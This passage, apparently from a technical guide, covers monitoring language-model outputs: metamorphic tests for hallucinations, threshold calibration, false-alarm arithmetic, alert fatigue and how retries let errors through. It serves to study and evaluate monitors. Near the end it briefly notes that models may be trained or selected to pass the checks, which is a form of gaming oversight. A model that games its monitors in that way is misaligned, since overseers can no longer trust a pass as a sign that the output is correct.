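About half the alarms are therefore correct. But 37% of the source answers were wrong, so flagging answers at random would have been correct 37% of the time.

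Even that small advantage mostly disappears when each task is considered separately. The next table shows the same calculation for each task.

| Task | Source answers that were wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 29% | 21% | 18% | 32% |
| Question answering | 24% | 13% | 12% | 25% |
| Sentiment analysis | 18% | 28% | 27% | 19% |
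| Relation extraction | 87% | 34% | 31% | 88% |

Within each task, the test flagged wrong and right answers at nearly the same rate, and rounding in the published figures could account for most of the differences. Precision was almost equal to the share of wrong answers, as it would be if the test flagged answers at random.

The averages look better because they mix the tasks. Relation extraction had both the most wrong answers and the most violations, so violations and wrong answers seem to go together across all four tasks. That pattern would not help an operator who runs only one of them. The 87% is probably also too high, because many pairs of names have several correct relationships and the comparison with the label can reject a valid one.

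The table combines all the relations, and some may work better than others. The source answer was wrong in about 41% of the paraphrase relation's alarms, compared with about 56% of alarms when the model received the same input again. The two tests covered different mixtures of tasks, so this doesn't prove that rerunning is better, but it gives no reason to do the extra work of paraphrasing.

Testers read the same data more favourably because they are looking for faults in the model, whether in the source answer or the follow-up answer. Cho and colleagues single out the 11% of tests that raised an alarm although the source answer was right. These are false alarms for an operator, but the tests had probably found faults in the follow-up answers that the labelled data could not reveal.

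GPT-4's answers about the man who might have been performing show the difference. A tester can record the contradiction as a bug. But the user asked only the original question and received the right answer, "neutral", while GPT-4's wrong answer was to a question the monitor added.

The 62% figure and the 48% precision therefore don't conflict, because a violation counts as real in the first if either answer is faulty, but in the second only if the source answer is faulty.

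Before release, a team can run thousands of metamorphic tests without labelling anything and have people examine only the inputs that fail. Cho and colleagues also suggest comparing the violation rate before and after a change to the model or its prompt. If the test produces about the same number of false positives each time, a sudden increase in the violation rate probably means the change did some harm.

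### Comparing results that a program can read

The tests are more reliable when ordinary code can compare the outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes MRSQLGen, a method for testing models that turn questions into database queries. MRSQLGen runs the queries generated for two related questions and checks that the results are equal or that one contains the other.

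Suppose a user asks for all customers in France, then for all customers in France who ordered something this year. Every customer in the second list must also be in the first, just as a filtered table must contain only rows from the original. A program can test this exactly, without needing a judge to decide whether two paragraphs agree.

The input relation can still fail. If a model writes the follow-up question and changes "in France" to "from France", the new list may include people who have moved away. An engineer can avoid this by using a fixed template to add the extra condition.

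The comparison can show only that the two lists are inconsistent. If the second query wrongly includes a Belgian customer, the test raises an alarm even though the list the user sees is correct. If both queries look up the delivery address when the user meant the billing address, the second list will still be contained in the first, so the test passes despite the error.

### Rewording the answer

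Several methods try to catch invented facts in free text, where no program can compare results so directly. One of them, MetaQA, alters the model's answer instead of the question. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, describe four steps:

1. The model gives a short answer.
2. It rewrites the answer in several ways that keep the meaning and several that negate it.
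3. It judges separately whether each new sentence is true, replying "yes", "no" or "not sure".
4. A program scores the replies and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

If the answer is right, the reworded versions should be true and the negated ones false. Each reply that fits this pattern scores 0, each that contradicts it scores 1, and "not sure" scores 0.5.

In one example, a model answered that people use about 10% of their brains, which is a myth. It gave the same answer each time the question was repeated. But it labeled the sentence "The common estimate suggests that humans make use of around 10% of their brains" as false, and it accepted the claim that people use more than 10%. The answer scored 0.75 and raised an alarm. One of the supposed negations repeated the myth by stating that 90% of the brain is typically unused.

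Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that asks the same question several times and measures how well the answers agree. These are the averages for GPT-4o on three sets of questions:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | 70% | 50% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 63% | 31% |

The published figures for two of the sets can also be used to calculate the false alarm rate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, MetaQA flagged 46% of the wrong answers and about 4% of the right ones. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, it flagged 58% of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones.

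This separation is much clearer than in the LLMORPH data, though the tasks were different. That is probably because MetaQA has the model judge whether each of ten versions of a claim is true, whereas LLMORPH only compares two answers. SelfCheckGPT was the only other method compared, so the results don't show how much the rewording adds. Asking the model once whether its original answer was true might have achieved some of the improvement with far fewer model calls.

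DrHall, another method in the 2026 survey, changes how the model arrives at its answer. It has six basic relations and three composite ones. A relation may require the model to reason step by step, answer in several languages and take a vote, or use external knowledge. If the answer changes, at least one version is wrong. Answers in different languages can't match word for word, so the check has to compare their meaning, and the relations that use external knowledge need a source of that knowledge.

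A vote across languages could help with errors that come from the wording of the original question. But many myths appear in more than one language, and the model may have learned the claim about 10% of the brain in every language in the vote.

### Comparing answers with documents or known facts

Many companies connect a model to their own documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts MetaQA to RAG by judging claims against the retrieved passages instead of the model's memory.

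A model splits the answer into separate claims and writes reworded and negated versions of each. A judge model then decides whether the passages support or contradict each version. The scoring is the same as in MetaQA, except that the whole answer gets the score of its worst claim, so good claims can't offset an invented one.

Sok and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says ibuprofen is safe throughout pregnancy, although the retrieved text warns against taking it in the third trimester. The retrieved text contradicts the reworded claim and supports its negation, so the score is close to 1. The user can see which claim caused the alarm.

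The method has more trouble with a claim that the passages don't mention, which is one of the most common meanings of hallucination. The judge should reply "not sure" to every version of such a claim, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. Sok and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, but they define an alarm in one place as a score above the threshold and in another as a score at or above it. A completely invented claim would pass under the first definition, so it is safer to use the second or set a lower threshold.

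The evaluation covered 26 versions of the system on 67 answers from a company chatbot, 31 of which contained hallucinations. One of the best versions averaged 93% precision and 94% recall over five runs with different random seeds.

These figures are probably too optimistic. The researchers chose the best versions using the same 67 answers, and the repeated runs measured only random variation in the models, not performance on new questions. The share of wrong answers was also very high, at 46%. The published precision and recall imply about two false alarms among the 36 good answers, or 6%. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than half of the alarms would be correct.

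*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) describes tests that change a RAG system's documents but not the question. The tests make these changes either before or after the system splits the documents into passages, and a judge model decides whether the new answer is equivalent to the old one. In the study, people also check the judge's decisions and whether each change preserved the meaning. A loose relation goes wrong when the judge errs or a change alters the meaning, so any team that relies on such tests should have people check a sample of its own for both errors.

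Drowzee collects known facts from sources such as Wikipedia, uses logical rules to derive new ones, and turns the results into questions. Because it derives the answers from these facts, it doesn't need a judge's opinion of what is true. For instance, if one person died in 1905 and another was born in 1912, the rules can establish that they never met. Drowzee can then ask a model whether they met and compare its reply with the derived answer.

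According to Sok and colleagues, Drowzee found hallucination rates of 24.7% to 59.8% in six language models, using questions from nine fields. These rates measure how often the models failed on questions built to test them, so they don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use or how many of a monitor's alarms would be correct.

Drowzee suits testing before release, because at runtime users choose the questions, and most of those have no derived answer in a fact database. When the database does cover the subject, looking up the answer is simpler than testing the model on related questions.

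### How many calls each method needs

The number of extra model calls largely determines which methods an operator can afford to run on live answers. MetaQA needs two calls to write the new sentences and, with the ten sentences that Yang and colleagues recommend, ten more to judge them. MetaRAG needs one call to split the answer into claims. For M claims, with N reworded and N negated versions of each, the total is:

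1 + M × (2 + 2N)

An answer with five claims therefore takes 31 calls if N is 2 and 61 if N is 5. Some versions of MetaRAG use four judge models instead of one, which raises the total to 91 when N is 2.

| Method | What it alters | What it compares | What it needs | Extra calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMORPH, alteration by code | Input | Two answers | A similarity model for free text | 1 |
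| LLMORPH, alteration by a model | Input | Two answers | A similarity model for free text | 2 |
| MRSQLGen | Question | Results of two queries | The database | At least 1 |
| DrHall | How the model answers | Two or more answers | A way to match meanings, and sometimes outside knowledge | At least 1 per relation |
| MetaQA | Answer | Verdicts on ten sentences | The same model as judge | 12 |
| MetaRAG | Each claim in the answer | Verdicts based on retrieved passages | A judge model and documents | 31–61 for five claims |
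| Drowzee | Known facts | Answer and derived fact | A fact base | Not for live answers |

Calls differ in length, so the number of tokens is a better guide to price than the number of calls. Yang and colleagues found that MetaQA used 14 to 16 times as many tokens as answering the question alone. SelfCheckGPT used 18 to 22 times as many.

MetaRAG can require much more compute because the judge must process the retrieved passages again for every verdict. If the three passages in Sok and colleagues' system have 300 tokens each, the judge processes 45,000 passage tokens to give 50 verdicts on a five-claim answer, while the chatbot processed only 900 to write it.

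The delay is less of a problem than the price, since many of the calls can run at the same time. MetaQA adds two rounds of calls, one to write the sentences and one to judge them, and MetaRAG adds three, so a user might wait a few extra seconds.

For most live systems, only methods that add one or two calls are cheap enough to run on every answer, and even one extra call roughly doubles the cost. They make most sense for short outputs that code can compare exactly, such as a category, a number or a database query result. MetaQA and MetaRAG are better kept for a small sample of answers, or for cases where a mistake would do enough harm to justify the extra calls, such as advice about a drug. Even then, a single call to a judge model is worth trying first, since it may catch many of the same errors.

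### Models that are wrong in the same way twice

The main weakness of metamorphic testing is that a model passes if it makes the same mistake on both inputs. This explains most of the missed errors in the LLMORPH data, where 37% of source answers were wrong and nearly three quarters of those (27% of all source answers) passed. Cho and colleagues note that a wrong source answer often leads to a similarly wrong follow-up answer.

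The exact relation for squares has the same weakness. A faulty program that only removes the minus sign would return 12 for both 12 and −12. Because the two answers are equal, the program would pass the check, as it would for every other number.

Adding different relations can catch more errors. Doubling a number should multiply its square by four. The faulty program returns 12 for 12, so this relation requires it to return 48 for 24, but it returns 24 and fails the test. A program that returns 3x² passes both tests but fails a third, based on the rule that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1.

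For whole numbers, the second and third relations together define the task completely, as the two checks on a sorted list do. The second requires f(0) = 4 × f(0), so f(0) must be 0. The third then fixes f(1) as 1, f(2) as 4, and so on. The relations must hold for every number, though, not just the one a user entered.

No known set of relations defines a correct answer to an ordinary question, so an engineer can only choose changes to the input that are likely to disturb the cause of an error. Swapping two names may expose a model that ignores their order, and moving the relevant sentence within a passage may expose one that uses only the beginning. Ten paraphrases of one question are less useful, because an error that survives the first will probably survive most of the others.

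These methods have the most trouble with errors that a model makes consistently. MetaQA caught the myth about the brain only because the model labeled the claim false when prompted to judge it. If the model had labeled every rewording true and every negation false, the myth would have scored 0, the same as a true answer. With GPT-4o, MetaQA missed about half of the wrong answers overall.

Outside evidence can expose such errors only if the evidence is correct. If a company's handbook still gives last year's deadline for expense claims, a RAG system will repeat the old date, and the date will pass MetaRAG's check because the retrieved passages support it.

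## Setting thresholds, counting false alarms and acting on them

A check that rarely flags a correct output can still produce mostly false alarms, because correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a system produces 9,900 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones a day. A check with 60% recall catches 60 of the wrong ones. If its false alarm rate is 2%, it also flags 198 correct outputs, so only 60 of the 258 alarms (23%) are real. With the same recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags about 10 correct outputs, and 86% of the alarms are real.

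### Precision at a realistic base rate

For a base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When errors are rare, most alarms are real only if the false alarm rate f is below roughly b × r, which is 0.6% in the example. Raising recall helps much less than lowering f. With a 2% false alarm rate, even a check that caught every error would have a precision of only 34%.

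Precision measured on a test set is often too high because test sets contain a larger share of errors than real use does. If half the outputs in a test set were wrong, the check with a 2% false alarm rate would have a precision of 97%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that monitor language models, therefore recalculates precision for the base rate expected in real use.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) did this in *HALLMARK* for tools that look for invented citations in scientific papers. They assumed that 2% of citations are invented. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the invented citations and flagged 15% of the real ones, so at that rate about one alarm in nine would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 48% but flagged only 5% of the real ones, so about one in six would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% but flagged 70% of the real ones, so about one in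 39 would be correct.

### Setting a threshold from good outputs

An engineer can choose the threshold for a soft constraint without having any examples of errors. The method needs a score that is higher for more suspicious outputs, such as words per second, and a target α for the false alarm rate:

1. Collect n outputs that people have confirmed as correct.
2. Calculate the score of each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
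3. Take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when a new output scores above it.

```python
from math import ceil

def threshold(good_scores, target=0.01):
    n = len(good_scores)
    position = ceil((n + 1) * (1 - target))
    if position > n:
        return None          # too few examples for this target
    return sorted(good_scores)[position - 1]
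```

With 999 correct transcripts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If a new correct transcript comes from the same kind of source as these, its score is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 places in the order, and ten of those are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, whatever the distribution of speaking rates.

Statisticians call this conformal calibration, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes it. With 1,000 examples, the method adds little because the threshold is almost the same as the ordinary 99th percentile. It is more useful with small samples, where it shows whether there are enough examples for the target false alarm rate. If an engineer has 50 good outputs and sets the threshold at the highest score, the false alarm rate will average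 1 in 51, or about 2%. Reaching a 1% rate takes at least 99 examples, and reaching 0.1% takes at least 999.

The guarantee is also only an average over all the sets of examples that the engineer might have collected. One particular set may give a threshold that is too strict or too loose. The formula in *A Gentle Introduction* gives these ranges for a 1% target:

| Good outputs | Position of the threshold | True false alarm rate, nine times out of ten |
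|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99th | 0.05–3.0% |
| 499 | 495th | 0.4–1.8% |
| 999 | 990th | 0.5–1.6% |
| 9,999 | 9,900th | 0.8–1.2% |

The same guide recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes, but it illustrates this with a target rate of 10%, for which the true rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. With the same number of examples, the relative uncertainty is much larger for a 1% target.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on language models that score emails for signs of phishing or spam. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, thresholds based on 2,000 legitimate emails gave rates of 0.1% to 0.8% for three models. But the method controls only false alarms, and recall can fall a long way. For GPT-4o, recall was 56%, compared with 89% for a threshold chosen in the usual way, which had a false alarm rate of 1.5%.

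GPT-4o lost so much recall because its scores for the emails took only ten different values. Many emails had the same score, and no threshold can separate those. Invariant checks that produce counts have the same limitation. If a check counts repeated sentences and most good transcripts have zero or one, the engineer can set the limit at zero or one but can't get a false alarm rate between the two that those limits give.

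The set of "good" outputs also has to be free of errors. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that errors left in the set usually make the threshold too lenient, because they tend to have high scores. Suppose five of the 999 transcripts contain long invented passages that nobody noticed. If those five are among the nine transcripts that score above the threshold, only four of the nine are correct. The false alarm rate then drops to about half its target, and the check misses errors it should have caught.

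### When the inputs change

A threshold can become wrong without any change to the code. Bista and colleagues set a threshold on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection. One model's false alarm rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. Kim and colleagues found a larger shift for citations to papers published after a model's training data ended. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real citations in the main test and 76% of the newer ones.

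The overall false alarm rate can also be low when the threshold has never worked for one group. Suppose 5% of callers speak very fast and all the false alarms from a speech-rate check fall on them. An overall false alarm rate of 1% then means a rate of 20% for those callers. The engineer can set a separate threshold for each group if the program can identify each input's group. Each group then needs its own few hundred good examples.

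The number of alarms per day is the easiest warning sign to watch. If it rises from 258 to 400, either the model is making more errors or the check is raising more false alarms. Reading a sample of the new alarms will usually show which. If the number falls, a change of file format may have made the check return "not applicable" for everything.

To keep up with gradual change, the engineer can regularly recalculate the threshold from recent outputs. The set needs to include flagged outputs that people found to be correct. If it includes only outputs that passed the check, it has no scores above the old threshold, so a new threshold with a 1% target will be lower and reject about 1% of them. Together with the 1% that the old threshold already rejected, this raises the false alarm rate to about 2%, and the rate grows again with each update.

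### What a small audit proves

If someone reads 100 randomly chosen alarms and all of them are real, the check may still raise some false ones. With no false alarms among n, the highest share of false alarms consistent with the result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. For n = 100 the result is 2.95%, and 3/n is a good approximation. To show that fewer than 1% of alarms are false, the auditor needs about 300 alarms with no false ones.

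The 3% is a share of alarms, so precision is at least 97%. The false alarm rate could be far lower than 3%. If a check raises 70 alarms in 10,000 outputs, 3% of the alarms is about two outputs, or 0.02% of the total.

Reading alarms is therefore an efficient way to measure the false alarm rate. In the example with a rate of 0.1%, a person who reads all 70 alarms will find all ten false ones, while a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only one on average. Since nearly all outputs are correct, dividing the false alarms by the total outputs gives almost the exact rate.

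### Estimating recall

Missed errors are harder to count. In the example with 258 alarms, 9,742 outputs pass, and 40 of them are wrong. Someone who reads 500 of these at random can expect to find about two errors. Two errors would give an estimate of about 39 missed errors and a recall of 60 / (60 + 39), or 61%. But with so few errors in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. Reading 5,000 would narrow the range to roughly 50–72%.

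People also overlook errors when they read, which makes recall seem higher than it is. A judge model can read far more outputs, but it will overstate recall even more if it tends to miss the same errors as the check. Using several judges may not fix this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them had each been accepted by at least six of eight judge models.

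Another way to measure a check's recall is to plant errors in good outputs and count how many it catches. The engineer can plant as many errors as they want, but the result depends on which types they plant. Suppose half the planted errors in a ledger are deleted rows and half are altered amounts. A row count catches all the deletions and none of the alterations, so its measured recall is 50%. If only a quarter of the model's real errors are deletions and the rest are altered amounts, its recall in use is 25%. The engineer can correct for this by measuring recall for each type of error and weighting the results by how common each type is among real errors.

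Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones of the same general type. Sinha (*The Semantic Illusion*, 2025) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with its source documents, with thresholds set to catch about 95% of errors. When the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, the main detector raised no false alarms. On three collections of errors written by language models, it flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the correct answers. The questions and documents also differed between collections, so swapping may not explain the whole difference.

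Tests on artificial errors can also underestimate how many real errors a check will catch. Kim and colleagues made most of their false citations by changing real ones, and these rarely had more than one defect. Invented citations found in published papers usually had several, which gives a check more chances to catch them.

### Running several checks together

When a monitor combines several checks, their false alarms add up, but their catches overlap. Suppose one check catches 60 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and raises 10 false alarms. A second check catches 50 of the errors and raises 40 false alarms on other outputs, so its own precision is 56%. If the first check already catches 40 of those 50 errors, adding the second brings 10 new catches and 40 new false alarms. Only 20% of the extra alarms are real, and the monitor's precision drops from 86% to 58%.

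A check should therefore be judged by the errors that no other check catches. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from the detection of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, one detector had a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of detectors had a precision of 13% because the ensemble's false alarm rate was 9.4 times higher.

The combined false alarm rate of several checks can't exceed the sum of their individual rates, so an engineer can limit it by dividing a budget among the checks. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which describes a method for detecting hidden signals in generated text, uses this rule for two thresholds. Each is the highest score among 512 calibration examples, so each has a false alarm rate of at most 1/513, and together they have at most 2/513, or about 0.4%. With a budget of 1% and five checks, each check gets 0.2%, which requires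 at least 499 good outputs for calibration, and all five checks can use the same outputs.

Raising an alarm only when both checks fail produces fewer false alarms but also catches fewer errors. In the example, it would remove all 50 false alarms but catch only the 40 errors that both checks detect.

### Choosing a response by the cost of mistakes

| Response | If the alarm is real | If the alarm is false |
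|---|---|---|
| Log it | The error still reaches the user | Nothing is lost |
| Hold the output for a person | The person can correct it | Wasted reading time and a delay |
| Fall back, for example to the unsorted table | The user gets something safe but less useful | The user loses a good output |
| Send it to a more expensive detector | The detector usually confirms the error | One extra call |
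| Retry | The new output may be right, or wrong and unflagged | One extra call, and possibly a worse output |

Logging suits a new check whose precision nobody has measured yet. For the others, let G be what the response saves when the alarm is real, and H what it costs when the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile if:

precision > H / (G + H)

Suppose an undetected error costs a company 50 euros, and paying someone to read a flagged output costs 2 euros. Reading the output saves 48 euros if the alarm is real and wastes 2 if it is false, so the break-even precision is 4%. At 23% precision, a check is easily worth paying a human reader for. If the system instead discards every flagged output, and a good output is worth 20 euros, the break-even precision is 20 / (50 + 20), or 29%, and the same check would lose money.

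Two studies found that automatic responses to alarms help only if the monitor is fairly precise. One, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), examined monitors that interrupt a model's reasoning by inserting a marker of uncertainty. When the reasoning up to that point was sound, the interruption spoiled 13% or 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, depending on the marker. A monitor would need a precision of 56% or 59% for the interruptions to do more good than harm. The required precision varied considerably between models.

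*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) simulates robots that stop and start again whenever a monitor predicts failure. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves some time, but stopping a good one wastes the work already done and requires another attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would save time overall only if its false alarm rate stayed below 2.0–3.3%. The monitors tested looked useful in 61 of 75 comparisons based on standard measures of detection and timing, but none did better than never intervening in the 15 comparisons based on the time saved and lost by stopping. The result depends on failures wasting only time. If a failed attempt could break something, stopping it would be more valuable and a higher false alarm rate would be acceptable.

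Sending flagged outputs to a detector that needs more compute works well when the first check has low precision. Suppose a judge model confirms 90% of real errors but also labels 10% of correct outputs as errors. Of the 258 alarms, it would keep 54 real ones and about 20 false ones, raising precision from 23% to 73%. This takes 258 judge calls instead of 10,000, but the judge wrongly clears six errors. The estimate assumes the judge does as well on flagged outputs as on others, which may be optimistic.

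Kim and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for citations. Their program looks up each citation in databases and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, recall rose from 82% to 99% and the false alarm rate fell from 5.1% to 3.7%. When the same model reviewed every citation and could use the program as a tool, it wrongly flagged 43% of the real citations. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat the results as an upper bound.

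The response can also depend on how extreme the score is. Bista and colleagues clear any email whose score is typical of legitimate ones. They send it to an analyst if no more than 1 in 10 legitimate emails would look as suspicious, to a specialist at 1 in 100, and block it automatically at 1 in 200. The system can reverse a block. A hard constraint violation can justify an immediate block if the code and the recorded facts are reliable.

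### How people respond to frequent alarms

The calculations above assume that a person who receives an alarm reads it properly. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that clinicians override 49–96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides are justified because the alert was irrelevant to the patient.

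Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.6 million alerts sent to 112 clinicians over three and a half years. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

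These comparisons are between clinicians, and the clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less useful. The evidence on whether people tire of alarms over time is mixed. Acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline in this study, but Ancker and colleagues cite another in which the response rate to an alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

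*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital replaced the alert system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted more of them.

If reviewers dismiss half of the real alarms along with the false ones, a check with 60% recall prevents only 30% of the errors. Lowering its recall to 50% would prevent more errors if the remaining alarms were precise enough for reviewers to take them seriously. The finding about repeats also suggests grouping alarms. If a date format causes 40 rows of a table to fail the same check, the reviewer should get one alarm that lists all 40 rows.

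### What retrying does

Retrying needs no human and often produces an output that passes, but that output may pass because the check has missed an error.

Suppose a model always gets a certain input wrong, its wrong answers vary, and the check catches 90% of them. One try has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the check. If the system retries after each flagged answer, up to ten tries in total, the chance that the check catches all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that a wrong answer passes is about 65%.

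Iyengar gives an exact formula for the general case. Let p be the chance that one try is right, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. Each try is right and passes with probability a = p × (1 − f), and is wrong and passes with probability w = (1 − p) × (1 − r). The chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N tries is:

a / (a + w) × (1 − (1 − a − w)ᴺ)

If the system retries until an output passes the check, the chance of ending with a correct output approaches a / (a + w) as the number of allowed tries grows. Here a is the chance that a single try is correct and passes, and w is the chance that it is wrong and passes. For a check that catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms, the limit is 91% if the model is right half the time, 53% if it is right one time in ten, and 9% if it is right one time in a hundred.

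An average success rate makes retrying look more effective than it is, because some inputs are much harder than others. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% on 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

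Suppose the model always fails on 50 of 10,000 inputs and fails at random 0.5% of the time on the rest, so about 100 of its first answers are wrong. Suppose also that the check catches 90% of wrong answers and never flags a right one.

| Tries allowed | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Held after the last try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 9,945 | 14 | 41 |
| 3 | 9,945 | 19 | 36 |
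| 10 | 9,945 | 38 | 17 |

A single retry fixes nearly all the random failures. Further retries fix almost nothing and let more wrong answers through. An operator who tracked only held outputs would see them fall from 90 to 17 and might conclude that the system had improved, even though almost four times as many wrong answers were reaching users.

Hemmer and colleagues tested 100 scanned receipts. Sampling 16 answers per receipt nearly doubled the number that passed the check, but only one more receipt was entirely correct.

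Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the trade-off for models that write programs and retry until the code passes a set of tests. They gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a faulty one that passed. The best number of tries was often below ten, even though they subtracted nothing for computing. When a faulty program lost more points than a correct one earned, the best number of tries for a weak model could be zero.

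The 65% figure is a worst case in one respect, because if the model repeats exactly the same wrong answer, the check gives the same result every time and the chance of an unflagged error stays at 10%. Adding randomness to each retry, as Whisper does, helps the model recover from a random failure, but it also gives a persistent error more chances to appear in a form that passes the check.

The number of tries an answer needs to pass is evidence of whether it is correct. In the table's example, 0.1% of the answers that pass on the first try are wrong, compared with about 9% of those that pass on the second and 95% of those that pass on the third. Real inputs don't divide as neatly into two groups, so the contrast will usually be weaker. It still makes sense to record how many tries each output needed, allow one retry, and send anything that fails twice to a person.

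## What happens to the checks as models become more capable

A monitor's tuning goes out of date when a better model replaces the one it was tuned for. The new model makes fewer errors, and those that remain may break fewer invariants. Its developers may also have trained it, or selected its outputs, to pass the checks. These three changes make the monitor less effective in different ways, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

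### Rarer errors and less visible ones

Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs. An error is visible if it breaks the invariant that the check tests. The table covers 10,000 outputs from each of four hypothetical models.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors that are visible | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Wrong outputs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 500 | 90 | 85% | 5.3% |
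| 1% | Half | 50 | 99 | 34% | 0.51% |
| 10% | A tenth | 100 | 90 | 53% | 9.2% |
| 1% | A tenth | 10 | 99 | 9% | 0.91% |

With the weakest model, 85% of alarms are real, and the check nearly halves the error rate, from 10% of all outputs to 5.3% of those that pass. With the best model, only 9% of alarms are real, and the check lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.91%.

The middle rows change one factor at a time. Precision falls to 34% when errors become rarer but stay as visible as before, though the check still removes half of them. It falls less, to 53%, when errors stay common but become harder to see, but the check then misses nine tenths of them.

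A stricter threshold can restore precision to 85% with the best model, but the engineer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.018%. Setting a threshold that strict requires more than 5,000 confirmed good outputs. It would still miss the 90 errors in every 10,000 outputs that break no invariant, which only a different check can find.

A hard constraint stays precise as the model improves, because every violation is a real error. There is therefore little reason to remove the check, as long as nobody treats a pass as strong evidence that the output is correct.

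Reading the alarms may be worthwhile even at 9% precision, since the break-even precision was 4% in the earlier example of a 50-euro error. The larger risk is that reviewers stop paying attention when ten out of eleven alarms are false.

These visibility figures are invented, but some evidence supports the trend. In the DELEGATE-52 document tests, missing content, which a row count can detect, made up a much smaller share of the damage done by stronger models than of the damage done by weaker ones.

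### Arithmetic slips and misstated rules

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tests models on engineering problems for which a program can calculate every intermediate value. In the 2026 version, eleven models each answered 2,250 problems, generated from 150 templates that engineers wrote and certified.

One check recalculates each step from the numbers the model printed and flags any result that isn't a correct rounding of the recalculated value. For example, 0.92979 to the power of two thirds is 0.95263, so the check accepts 0.9526 but flags 0.95300. Experts reached a decision on 189 flagged calculations and found real slips in 171, a precision of about 90%. The check flagged none of the 6,875 calculations it tested in the reference solutions.

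Recall was much lower. Experts labelled every step of 300 answers from five other models, and some of the answers that ended correctly contained flawed steps. The arithmetic check and a judge model together found only 36% of these flawed steps. Nearly all of the flawed steps (175 of 178) were calculation slips, which the arithmetic check was built to find, but it skips any calculation it can't parse. The 36% comes from an earlier run. The current arithmetic check finds 43% by itself, so the pair would now find at least that many.

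The researchers also planted 60 misstated rules in correct solutions without changing any digits. One altered solution gives the hydraulic radius of a channel as its perimeter divided by its area, but then correctly divides the area by the perimeter: 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m. The deterministic checks flagged none of the misstated rules. Four judge models, shown one step at a time, labelled between 13% and 37% of them as errors.

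That zero applies to checks that compare numbers. Dimensional analysis would have caught the misstated rule for the hydraulic radius, because perimeter divided by area gives one over a length, but the answer is in metres. It wouldn't catch a misstated rule with the right dimensions.

Unit errors have almost disappeared from the models' own mistakes on these problems. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and named the most basic error. An expert named a unit error in only one of the 411 readings, and the other two experts disagreed. In the medical physics worksheets, 14 of the 150 planted errors were unit slips, so those worksheets probably make a conversion check look more useful than it would be here. The count of unit errors in the models' answers could be slightly low, because an expert who found a wrong formula stopped there and didn't record any later unit slip.

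Arithmetic errors are still common. The experts attributed 87 of the 137 wrong answers to calculation, so a program that repeats the sums could still catch many of them. But calculation accounted for 88% of the readings on easy problems and only 57% on advanced ones, where wrong formulas and wrong assumptions were more common. If people give better models harder work, the share of errors that the program can catch may fall for that reason too.

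### Flag rates are a poor way to rank models

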